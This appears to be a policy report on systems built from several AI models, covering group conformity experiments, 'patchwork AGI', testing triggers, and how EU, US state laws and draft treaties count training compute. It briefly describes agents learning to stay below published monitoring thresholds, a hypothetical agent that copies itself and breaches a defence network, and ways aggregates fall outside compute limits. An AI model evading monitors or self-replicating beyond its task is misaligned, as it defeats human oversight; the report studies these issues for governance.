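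De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer a mathematical account of how a group can settle on a view that its members lean against. They put 50 copies of a model in a group and offered them two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. At each step, one copy saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. Let m be the share supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion nearly always followed an S-shaped curve:

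P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here h is the model's own leaning and β is the strength of its tendency to follow the majority. If β = 2 and h = 0.1, a copy in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time, but less than 3% of the time when all the others have chosen the second. A group that starts with everyone on the second opinion can therefore stay there for a long time, with about 97% of copies supporting a view that each leans against. If h is 0.3 instead, a copy in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 77% of the time, and a group that starts on the second opinion moves to the first. The threshold for β = 2 is about h = 0.27.

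By this calculation, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents. The share was 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. Renewable energy against fossil fuels couldn't trap the Gemma group, because Gemma's leaning was too strong. "Aligned" in this study means only that a model follows its own default opinion, so a trapped group isn't necessarily dangerous. Evaluators can't tell from one copy's opinion how strongly it conforms or where the group will start.

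*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found related effects when copies of a model had to agree on one of two words. Depending on the model and the words, groups amplified an individual bias, reversed it, or developed a bias that individuals did not have.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several such studies, including those by Shen and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues, and cautions that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The groups may only have exposed existing faults. Better tests of single agents could find those, but only a test of the group can find faults that interaction creates. The transcripts from the consultancy suggest that both kinds of fault were present.

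All these group experiments also used copies of a single model. This isolates the effect of interaction, but it doesn't show whether models from different developers would restrain one another more or less than copies do.

### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that this level of ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI".

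The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may solve a very hard problem and then fail at an easy one, and the tools and scaffolds that developers add make agents even more specialised. A top model also costs too much for most jobs, so customers have reason to buy cheaper specialists. Common standards for communication between agents, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let these specialists find one another and pass on work. As the network grows, more tasks reach an agent that can do them.

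Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. One agent finds company filings and market news, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and an orchestrator writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. General ability would require this kind of collaboration across most kinds of human work. It might develop slowly, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at dividing tasks. It might not need a central orchestrator, and people could fill some of the gaps by doing narrow jobs for the network.

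Such a network would have no release date and perhaps no single owner, so there would be no obvious party to test it before use. Tomašev and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to monitor the network while it runs. Evaluators should track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete but no single member can, and how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities. They should also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, since these could become the core of a more general system. Some alarm thresholds should stay secret, because capable agents might learn to stay just below published ones.

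Eric Drexler set out an earlier form of this idea in 2019, in a framework called Comprehensive AI Services. According to Tomašev and colleagues, he thought superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to its own task, than from one all-purpose agent. Their paper is mainly about how to govern such a network. They propose a controlled market in which agents have verified owners, keep tamper-proof records and lose a deposit if they cause harm.

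However, single models may stay ahead of networks. In 2025, Tomašev and colleagues cited evidence that most models could manage only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is less that only a network can do. Developers also tend to build the gains from systems into later models. Cost is a stronger argument for networks, because a firm may still prefer a cheap specialist model for routine work even if one expensive model could do everything.

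Tomašev and colleagues accept that if agents remain expensive to deploy and connect, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come later. They expect AI agents to coordinate more easily than people, since agents can exchange information very quickly and an orchestrator can deal with each one directly. Experiments so far give only mixed support for this. Some teams of agents did much better on work that was easy to divide, but others used up their budgets on messages.

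Members may also catch one another's errors. A verifier improved TRINITY's accuracy when it worked alongside the other roles, and a rule that lets any member block an answer can make an aggregate stricter than any of its members. But review works only if the reviewer notices the problem and the others act on it, and in the consultancy and software teams often neither happened. Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, provided the layers mostly fail in different circumstances. Members of an aggregate may not meet that condition, since Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

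One advantage of a network over a single model is that its agents have to communicate, and an overseer can read messages more easily than a model's internal calculations. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this could make a network easier to govern. It would help only overseers with access to the messages, which commercial operators may keep private.

Patchwork AGI is still speculative, but the advice to compare a group's capabilities with those of its members is sound even for a small commercial aggregate.

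### Who should test, and what should trigger a new test

In the running example, the operator should be mainly responsible for testing the assistant, because it chooses the members and the orchestrator and decides when to change them. It can run the tests through the APIs, while A's owner may see only fragments of the users' requests.

The owners still need to test their models, because they know how they trained them and, unlike the operator, can run tests that need access to the weights. Xia and Zhu distinguish between the company that produces a model, the company that offers a product, and the organisation that uses the product. They warn that producers' internal evaluations tend to leave out the other two. For example, a hospital that connects the assistant to patient records has created a system that neither the owners nor the operator has tested. The hospital should test that connection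 itself or pay someone to do so.

An operator that tests its own product has a reason to test it leniently. Tomašev and colleagues point out that safety checks add cost and delay, so careful suppliers may lose business to careless ones. They want independent overseers with the power to investigate and intervene. For legal responsibility, they draw on company law, under which a firm can be liable as a whole even when no single employee caused the harm. Under the same approach, a victim would not have to prove which member of an aggregate was at fault.

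Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, memory and filters, but in an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect real services. It also advises them to decide beforehand which failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur. Where no absolute standard exists, they can compare the system with its previous version. If the system fails, testing its components separately can help to locate the cause. For an aggregate, the evaluator also needs the messages between members, because these may contain an objection that the final answer omits.

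Singapore AISI recommends keeping a regression set, a fixed collection of tests to rerun after the system changes, and deciding in advance what will prompt a fuller reassessment. The evidence on model merging and groups of models suggests the following triggers.

| Change | Why the old result may fail | Minimum new test |
|---|---|---|
| New member, or new version of one | It may refuse less, conform more or have new abilities | The new member alone, then the whole system |
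| Member removed | It may have been the one that raised objections | Refusals and unasked behaviour of the whole system |
| New orchestrator, or new instructions for it | Members will see different parts of each request | All safety tests of the whole system |
| New tool or data source | It may supply the missing part of a harmful task | Capabilities that the tool could affect, then refusals |
| New voting rule, speaking order or number of rounds | The same members can reach a different decision | Refusals and unasked behaviour of the whole system |
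| New merge, even of tested models | Safety skills may not survive | All safety tests of the merged model |

Changes to the speaking order are worth including, even though they may look minor. Großmann cites a study in which reordering the agents substantially changed their decisions, although the models and instructions stayed the same.

Running the full tests after every change would be expensive, and an operator that updates its product each week might never finish them. A reasonable compromise is to run the regression set after each change and save the full tests for a new orchestrator, a clearly more capable member or a tool that can act outside the system. The operator should also run the regression set on a schedule, because the owner of A could update the model behind its API without telling anyone.

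## How do current laws count a system made of several models?

Under the main AI laws, who has to test and report depends largely on how much compute was used to train a model. In the European Union, the total includes the compute used to train every model in a merge, but apparently not that used to train separate models that share a router. Three American states count the compute one developer used to train one model, so a company that only combines other firms' models generally has no duties under their laws.

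### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's summary, *AI Act* (2025). An aggregate can fall under both sets of rules. The company that developed a member model is usually responsible for that model, and the company that sells the combination is responsible for the system.

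The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act's rules for models. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the Commission's download page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 version.

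Under the EU AI Act, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Its provider has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

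Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that they will reach it. They can argue that their model isn't among the most advanced, but not that their safeguards have made a powerful model safe.

The rules for systems depend more on their use. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI, while the rules for certain high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. A general-purpose assistant may therefore be subject to few rules as a system, however many models it contains.

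### What counts towards the EU limit

An annex to the guidelines explains how to work out a model's training compute. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Included | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests |
| Training of all the models whose weights went into a merge | Training of a parent model used in distillation |
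| Generating private synthetic data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of an earlier model whose weights served as the starting point | Training of helper models, such as those that score answers during training |

Synthetic data is model output that a developer uses for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

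Providers can estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's design. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. For many large language models, the design method is simpler:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

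A provider may report an estimate if it believes the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. A provider whose model actually took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 9.3 × 10²⁴ in good faith, which is below the limit. For models near the limit, this margin can matter as much as the rules about what to include.

### The same three models, merged, routed or distilled

Suppose a company has trained three models from scratch, using 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each, which is below the EU's threshold. If the company merges them, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above the threshold. If the company puts them behind a router instead, each still counts as a separate model at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the company has nothing to notify.

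The merged total is this simple only because the three models share no base model, and models trained separately from scratch seldom merge well. Suppose instead that all three started from one base model that took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that each then had 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. Counting the base three times gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ again, but counting it once gives 5 × 10²⁴. The annex doesn't specify which count to use. Counting the base once seems more natural, because the company used that compute only once, and many practical merges would then stay below the threshold.

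Distillation lowers the figure much further. Suppose the routed assistant generates a trillion tokens of text, using members with 100 billion parameters each. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a new model with 10 billion parameters on that text adds 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the formula above. The new model's total is 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, under 3% of the limit, because the compute that trained the members doesn't count.

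| Arrangement | Figure to compare with 10²⁵ | Above the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Merge of three models trained from scratch | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Merge of three models with a shared base, counted once | 5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Three models behind a router | 4 × 10²⁴ each | No |
| New model distilled from the routed assistant | 2.6 × 10²³ | No |

These differences don't match what is known about capability. When Hitit and colleagues merged public models, even the most reliable method usually gained less than 1%, yet merging is the only arrangement here that can push a combined total above the threshold. Treating routed models separately is easier to defend, since a router that passes on one member's answer can't correctly answer a question that every member would get wrong. An orchestrator sometimes can, because it combines partial work from several members. The guidelines' approach therefore fits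 a plain router reasonably well and an orchestrator less well.

The parts of the guidelines that cover definitions, providers and training compute don't mention routers, ensembles or orchestrators. The natural reading is that the member models remain separate, because the guidelines treat a model inside a system as a model with its own provider. A regulator could try to count the system as one model, since the guidelines define "model" broadly and count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and Sakana AI markets Fugu as "a single foundation model". But the broad definition is meant to keep successive versions of one provider's model together, so it gives little support for combining several companies' models.

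The orchestrator may itself be a model, with its own compute to count. Sakana ran the member models to train Fugu's router, and those runs arguably count as generating private synthetic data, but training the members does not.

It is also unclear whether people who merge models they didn't train become providers of the result. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Averaging the weights of three equally large models takes almost no compute, but training the two added models took twice as much as training the first. The guidelines don't specify which figure to use.

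### Could the Commission act anyway?

The 10²⁵ threshold is only a presumption, so a model below it can still fall under the stricter rules. The Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks to it, through supplementary legislation called a delegated act.

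The Commission could use this power to designate the distilled model, which is plainly a model and might be far more capable than its compute suggests. It could also designate a single strong member of a routed system. Designating the combination would be harder, because the Act allows the Commission to designate "a general-purpose AI model", and the operator's lawyers could argue that their product is a system rather than a model. If no member is among the most advanced models by itself, the Commission would have to win that argument before it could use the power.

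The gap matters less when the individual models are large. Models A, B and C from the running example each exceed the EU's threshold, so their providers must assess each model's risks. But an assessment of A alone could easily miss what A and B can do together.

The operator might even become responsible for a model it can't inspect. Suppose A's owner has never offered A in the EU and has clearly excluded its use there. If the operator still puts A into an assistant for European customers, the guidelines treat the operator as A's provider. The operator would then have to evaluate and document A with only API access.

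### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for developers of the largest models, all with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this matches the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. The number comes from that order, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

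California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law doesn't mention merging, synthetic data or distillation.

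The duties fall on the frontier developer, meaning whoever trained or began training the model with that much compute. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

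Under this law, none of the owners of the three models in the running example is a frontier developer, because each model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, although their sum is above that. A lawyer could argue for adding them up because the law defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", which might describe the whole assistant. But the argument would probably fail, because the operator trained only C and so did not use 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

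Suppose instead that A had taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A's owner would have to report on A, and supplying it for combination with other software would count as deploying it. If the assistant then caused a disaster to which A had not materially contributed, the law's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude the harm. Whether A had materially contributed could be hard to determine when three models had been rewriting one another's drafts. The operator would have no duties as a frontier developer in either case.

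New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it also covered models distilled from a frontier model, and it identified large developers by their spending on compute. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 limited the distillation clause to models whose own compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment removed the clause and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The Act received its final signature on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

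New York's amended law leaves out most companies that build aggregates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company isn't a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on other companies' models, including through an API.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the main addition is a yearly independent third-party audit of each large frontier developer. An auditor could therefore examine the company that trained A if A were above the threshold, but the law doesn't give auditors similar access to the company that combined A with B and C.

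| Law | Compute line | What the total covers | Who has the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the guidelines apply it | 10²⁵ | Training, merged weights and private synthetic data, but not distillation parents | The model's provider |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original training run and the developer's later modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
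| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Follows California's approach; the distillation clause is gone | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Closely follows the other two states | As in California, with yearly audits for large developers |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. As more models pass that threshold, fewer aggregates will consist entirely of models that these laws don't cover. The owners would then have duties for each covered model, but the laws still wouldn't require anyone to assess the combination.

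California's SB 53 leaves out smaller companies, and its stated purposes include avoiding burdens on companies behind the frontier. The law also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may then require further legislation.

### The export controls of June 2026

A government can also restrict particular models by name, without a compute threshold. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models became available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order issued that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

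Sakana AI launched Fugu on 22 June, while both models were unavailable. It advertised Fugu Ultra as matching Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, "without the risk of export controls". Sakana says the member models are entirely swappable, so if one supplier cuts off access, Fugu sends the work to others.

The claim has some basis, because the June action left Anthropic's Opus 4.8 available and Fugu's pool also included models from Google and OpenAI. If aggregates of permitted models can match a restricted one, controls on single models will be less effective. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the comparison relied on Anthropic's published scores for its own models, and at least one experienced user found Ultra's results worse than Fable's.

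But Fugu still depends on its suppliers. All three members Sakana named in June came from American companies, so the government that restricted Fable could restrict them too. Fugu's scores also rose in July when newer frontier models joined the pool, which suggests its quality depends heavily on access to them.

Replacing a member model protects customers if one supplier leaves, but not if a government restricts several suppliers at once. Open-weight models give better protection, because nobody can withdraw copies that an operator has already downloaded. Sakana said at launch that it planned to add more open models and models of its own to Fugu. It has not published a test of how well Fugu works without its commercial members.

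### What counts as one AI?

These rules rest on the more basic question of where one AI ends and another begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this question with a story set in 2030. Someone lets a Claude agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7, and uses small Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in this group had connected to a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish who controlled the agent that approved the connection.

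Arbel and colleagues separate two tasks. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a responsible person or company. Thick identification divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that misbehaved. They argue that the law will need thick identification because owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do.

They illustrate the point with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If each twin is content whenever either of them gets her way, punishing only one won't work either, because she will gladly take the blame for both. The law therefore has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second.

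Aggregates make this sorting difficult because models from different companies may work towards one goal, an operator may replace all the members one by one, and two models can behave alike in a test while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues point out that SB 53 has the same gap. It requires large developers to assess whether a model might evade human control, but doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of copies and creates subagents.

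Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run and people own. Its owners would have to register publicly, and its contracts and payments would be valid only with a digital certificate linking each one to the owners. For thick identification, they rely on incentives. An A-corp would hold the money and compute that its AIs need, so the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with others that have the same goals. A-corps that shared control with the wrong AIs would run out of resources and disappear.

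The incentive argument is speculative because it assumes that AI agents have fairly stable goals and can judge each other's goals. For a commercial aggregate, part of the problem is easier than in the story because customers know which company they pay, but dividing responsibility between that company and its suppliers is harder. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that current liability frameworks assume a single agent, even though companies already build products from several firms' agents.

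An A-corp also wouldn't show how capable an aggregate is or how much compute went into it. The best way to count depends on the purpose. A court awarding compensation to a victim needs to find an owner, while a regulator deciding what to test needs to know what the aggregate can do.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

The most direct fix would be to add up the members' training compute whenever a company sells them as one product. This would stop an operator from avoiding the compute threshold by using a router instead of a merge. But it would also count several modest models the same as one very large one, and the operator often doesn't know its suppliers' figures. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model uses a standard figure if it can't find out or estimate the original compute. A rule for aggregates could do the same.

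New York's original distillation clause is another option. It covered a student of a frontier model even if training the student took less than 10²⁶ operations, as long as the compute cost more than $5 million. The distilled model in the example above would have cost far less, so the clause would not have covered it even if its teacher had been a frontier model. A lower cost threshold would cover such models, but it would also cover students with little ability. Regulators also can't easily tell from a finished model which others it learned from. A clause could instead apply to students that keep most of the teacher's performance on dangerous tasks, whatever they cost.

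Legislators could put duties on companies rather than on models. The three states already use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heaviest duties, but a company only counts as a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. If the states dropped that condition, a large company that sells an aggregate would be covered however it combined the member models. Small companies would still not be covered, including any start-up that built a very capable system from other firms' models.

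Testing what the product can do would deal with the problem most directly. The EU could let the Commission designate systems as well as models, so that the stricter rules could apply to an orchestrated assistant that performs like the most advanced models. But companies can estimate compute before they train a model, whereas they can't know a test result until the system exists, and the result may change with the next update. Compute could remain the first filter for single models, and capability tests could be used for products that combine several.

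California could consider such changes every year. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It must consider how simple the definitions are to apply and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A definition that added up several suppliers' training compute would be hard to apply and to verify unless the suppliers had to disclose their figures.

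Even today's simpler totals rely on figures that providers report themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter to EU leaders from several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check them, including the compute figures.

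## How would treaty limits apply to several models used as one?

As of December 2026, no treaty in force limits AI models by their training compute or capabilities. Governments have held talks about AI and signed declarations, but international limits on models exist only as proposals. In a November paper, *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) still asks what rival powers would need before they could agree to pause the most advanced AI.

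The proposals that give figures all limit training compute, so they have the same difficulty with aggregates as the domestic laws.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to superintelligence development. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would monitor training and chips.

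The drafters call their numbers best guesses. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 kept the limits unchanged and added that MIRI doesn't expect states to adopt the draft without intermediate steps. Scher and colleagues also kept the main limits in a 2026 conference version and wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

| Type of training | Limit (FLOP) | What happens above the limit |
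|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10²² | The developer needs approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Post-training | 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

In the draft, a training run is any computation that optimises an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. Pre-training is the first large stage, and post-training is any run after it, as well as all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers count the operations they performed or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher, so they can't lower the total by changing the number format.

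The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. It therefore excludes most ways of building an aggregate, since they don't change the members' parameters.

### Three models below the limit

Suppose a developer trains three new models with 8 × 10²³ FLOP each. Each run is 80 times the monitoring threshold, so the developer must report its code, data and estimated compute, and wait for approval from American and Chinese inspectors. But each run is below the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft prohibits none of them. The developer can have the three models vote, or put them under an orchestrator. Training the combined system took a total of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what the draft allows for a single model.

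None of the fifteen articles adds up models that a developer trained separately. Two passages in the definitions come close, though.

The draft's list of activities that count as a training run includes large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many candidate models with different settings to find the best settings. If the three models were candidates in one search, the search might count as a single run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would prohibit. A developer that organised the same work as three projects would be within the rules.

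The other is the definition of AI as "a computational system", which could describe the whole product. The commentary also refers to the total operations used to train "an AI". A government could argue that the three models are one AI and that their training operations should be added together. The argument is weak, because the limits apply to training runs and nobody trained the combination in a single run.

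Building the orchestrator would rarely exceed any threshold. Suppose the developer trains it on 100,000 practice tasks, and the members generate 20,000 tokens per task. If every member has 100 billion parameters, producing those two billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Even if all of this counts as training the orchestrator, it is 4% of the monitoring threshold. An orchestrator that only follows written instructions needs no training.

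Averaging the three models' weights may not be a training run either, since a plain average involves no search or learning. Under the EU's guidelines, however, the compute used to build all three would count.

If the combination were as good as a single model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a generous assumption, the gap would equal just under ten months of ordinary progress in algorithms. This is based on an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. MIRI suggested in December 2025 that developers who are catching up with existing models may gain as much as 60-fold a year, which would reduce the gap to about eleven weeks. Three models that merely vote would probably gain less than assumed here, because models often make the same mistakes.

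However, the treaty would not limit the number of models. Training a hundred models of this size would take 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would see each one when they approved it, but the report MIRI describes doesn't have to list which models the developer plans to combine.

### The draft adds up chips

Scher and colleagues did write an aggregation rule for hardware. It defines any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) as a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared and monitored facility. In one of their examples, three servers in the same building have eight H100s each. Each server is below the limit, but the rule covers them because together they have 24.

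Under the draft, chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, or have been networked "to perform workloads together". The draft also forbids states from splitting up clusters to avoid the rule.

The test of working together could cover some aggregates that the training limits miss. For example, three models might run on three eight-chip servers in different cities and send one another text. A model that writes 100 tokens a second sends a few thousand bits a second, millions of times less than the 25-gigabit threshold. But the servers work on one task, so they arguably form a cluster of 24 H100s. The owner would then have to move them to a monitored facility but could keep running the aggregate there. Most commercial models already run in data centres far above the 16-chip limit, so the test would change nothing for them.

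It would be easy to write a similar rule under which models count together if an operator has connected them to perform tasks together. Deciding what should happen to models that count together would be harder. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on combined training compute would prohibit any product that used even one of these models, although the draft deliberately allows people to keep using them.

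### How the drafters would probably answer

Scher and colleagues could reply that three such models are harmless. They set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, with some room for progress in algorithms. The three models' total training compute is also lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a single model near the state of the art in August 2025. This is a good answer for small groups of new models, but it gets weaker as the number of models grows.

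They could also point to their limits on research in Article VIII, which restricts new training methods that would significantly improve general-purpose AI systems, and any training method "specifically optimized to evade" the compute limits. A developer who trained the parts of one large network separately to stay under 10²⁴, then joined them, might well break this rule. The article therefore gives the coalition some protection against developers who use methods like FlexOlmo's to evade the limits.

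The article is less clear about orchestration. Its text mentions training methods, while the commentary explains that the ban would also need to cover advances in the algorithms that models use at inference. The text seems to cover a new way to train an orchestrator, such as the Conductor's. Only the commentary seems to cover better instructions for an orchestrator, and the definition that leaves out prompting suggests that they aren't covered. Research limits also can't withdraw what is already public, and anyone can set up a vote or a simple router without new research.

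Chip monitoring would be of limited help with aggregates. Article VII is meant to show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Inspectors could require slow connections between chips, since training needs much more bandwidth than inference. An aggregate would easily meet this requirement, because its members run separately and exchange only text.

All of these answers work better for models trained after the agreement than for those that already existed. The invented assistant's members A, B and C took 6, 5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If they existed before the agreement, their owners could keep offering them and the operator could keep combining them. With approval, each owner could add up to 10²³ FLOP of post-training, which for A is one six-hundredth of the original amount. The operator could train a small orchestrator without approval. The strongest aggregates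 under this treaty would thus consist of models trained before its limits took effect.

The drafters partly acknowledge this. They write that their framework concentrates on training, and that governments would have to control inference as well if a trained system could cause a catastrophe through inference. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. The best models can now finish much longer tasks than those available then, so negotiators would have to make that judgement again, for combinations of models as well as single ones.

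The coalition would have some ways to respond. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could immediately change the compute limits for thirty days, but lowering the limits on training wouldn't affect models already in use. Inspectors could order chips to be turned off if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. According to the commentary, the coalition might also ban countries outside the agreement from using AI models through APIs, which would stop operators in those countries from building on members' models.

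Article XIII is the best place to add a rule on aggregates. It lets the Technical Body test models from declared training runs and use the results to revise the limits. One reason the commentary gives for testing is that a new prompting method might make an old model much better. A new orchestrator might do the same. But the article covers only models from declared training, so the drafters would need to extend it to older models and to products that combine several models.

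### Counting everything behind an answer

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a more inclusive way to count computation in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* (2025). It starts from an AI's output, such as one answer, and traces back to every earlier computation that could have changed the answer if its result had been different. This set of computations is the answer's "compute causal graph". It includes the computation that produced the answer, the training of the model, and the preparation of its data. If another model generated some of the data, that model's training is included too. The tracing stops only where a person has significantly changed the material.

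Aguirre derives three quantities from this graph.

- Training Compute is everything in the graph of one neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is everything in the graph of one output. It includes all the networks that contributed, along with their Training Compute.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous one.

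If all three models of 8 × 10²³ FLOP contribute to an answer, its Output Compute is at least 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI draft never calculates this combined total. Because the graph is a set, a base model that several members share should count only once, which settles a point that the EU's guidelines leave open.

Aguirre's example treaty caps Training Compute at 10²⁷ FLOP and the Inference Compute Rate at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, but it doesn't limit Output Compute. The training cap applies to each network separately, so whether it restricts an aggregate depends on how the operator built the aggregate.

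The table compares the two proposals. In each case, the operator starts with three separately trained models, each at 80% of the proposal's limit, or 8 × 10²³ FLOP per model under MIRI's proposal and 8 × 10²⁶ under Aguirre's.

| How the operator combines them | MIRI draft | Aguirre's cap on Training Compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program counts votes | Allowed | Allowed |
| One member directs the others by following written instructions | Allowed | Allowed |
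| A small orchestrator learns from the members' results | Allowed, since only its own training counts | Prohibited, since the members' training counts too |
| The operator averages their weights | Probably allowed | Prohibited |
| A new small model learns from their answers | Allowed, since only its own training counts | Prohibited |

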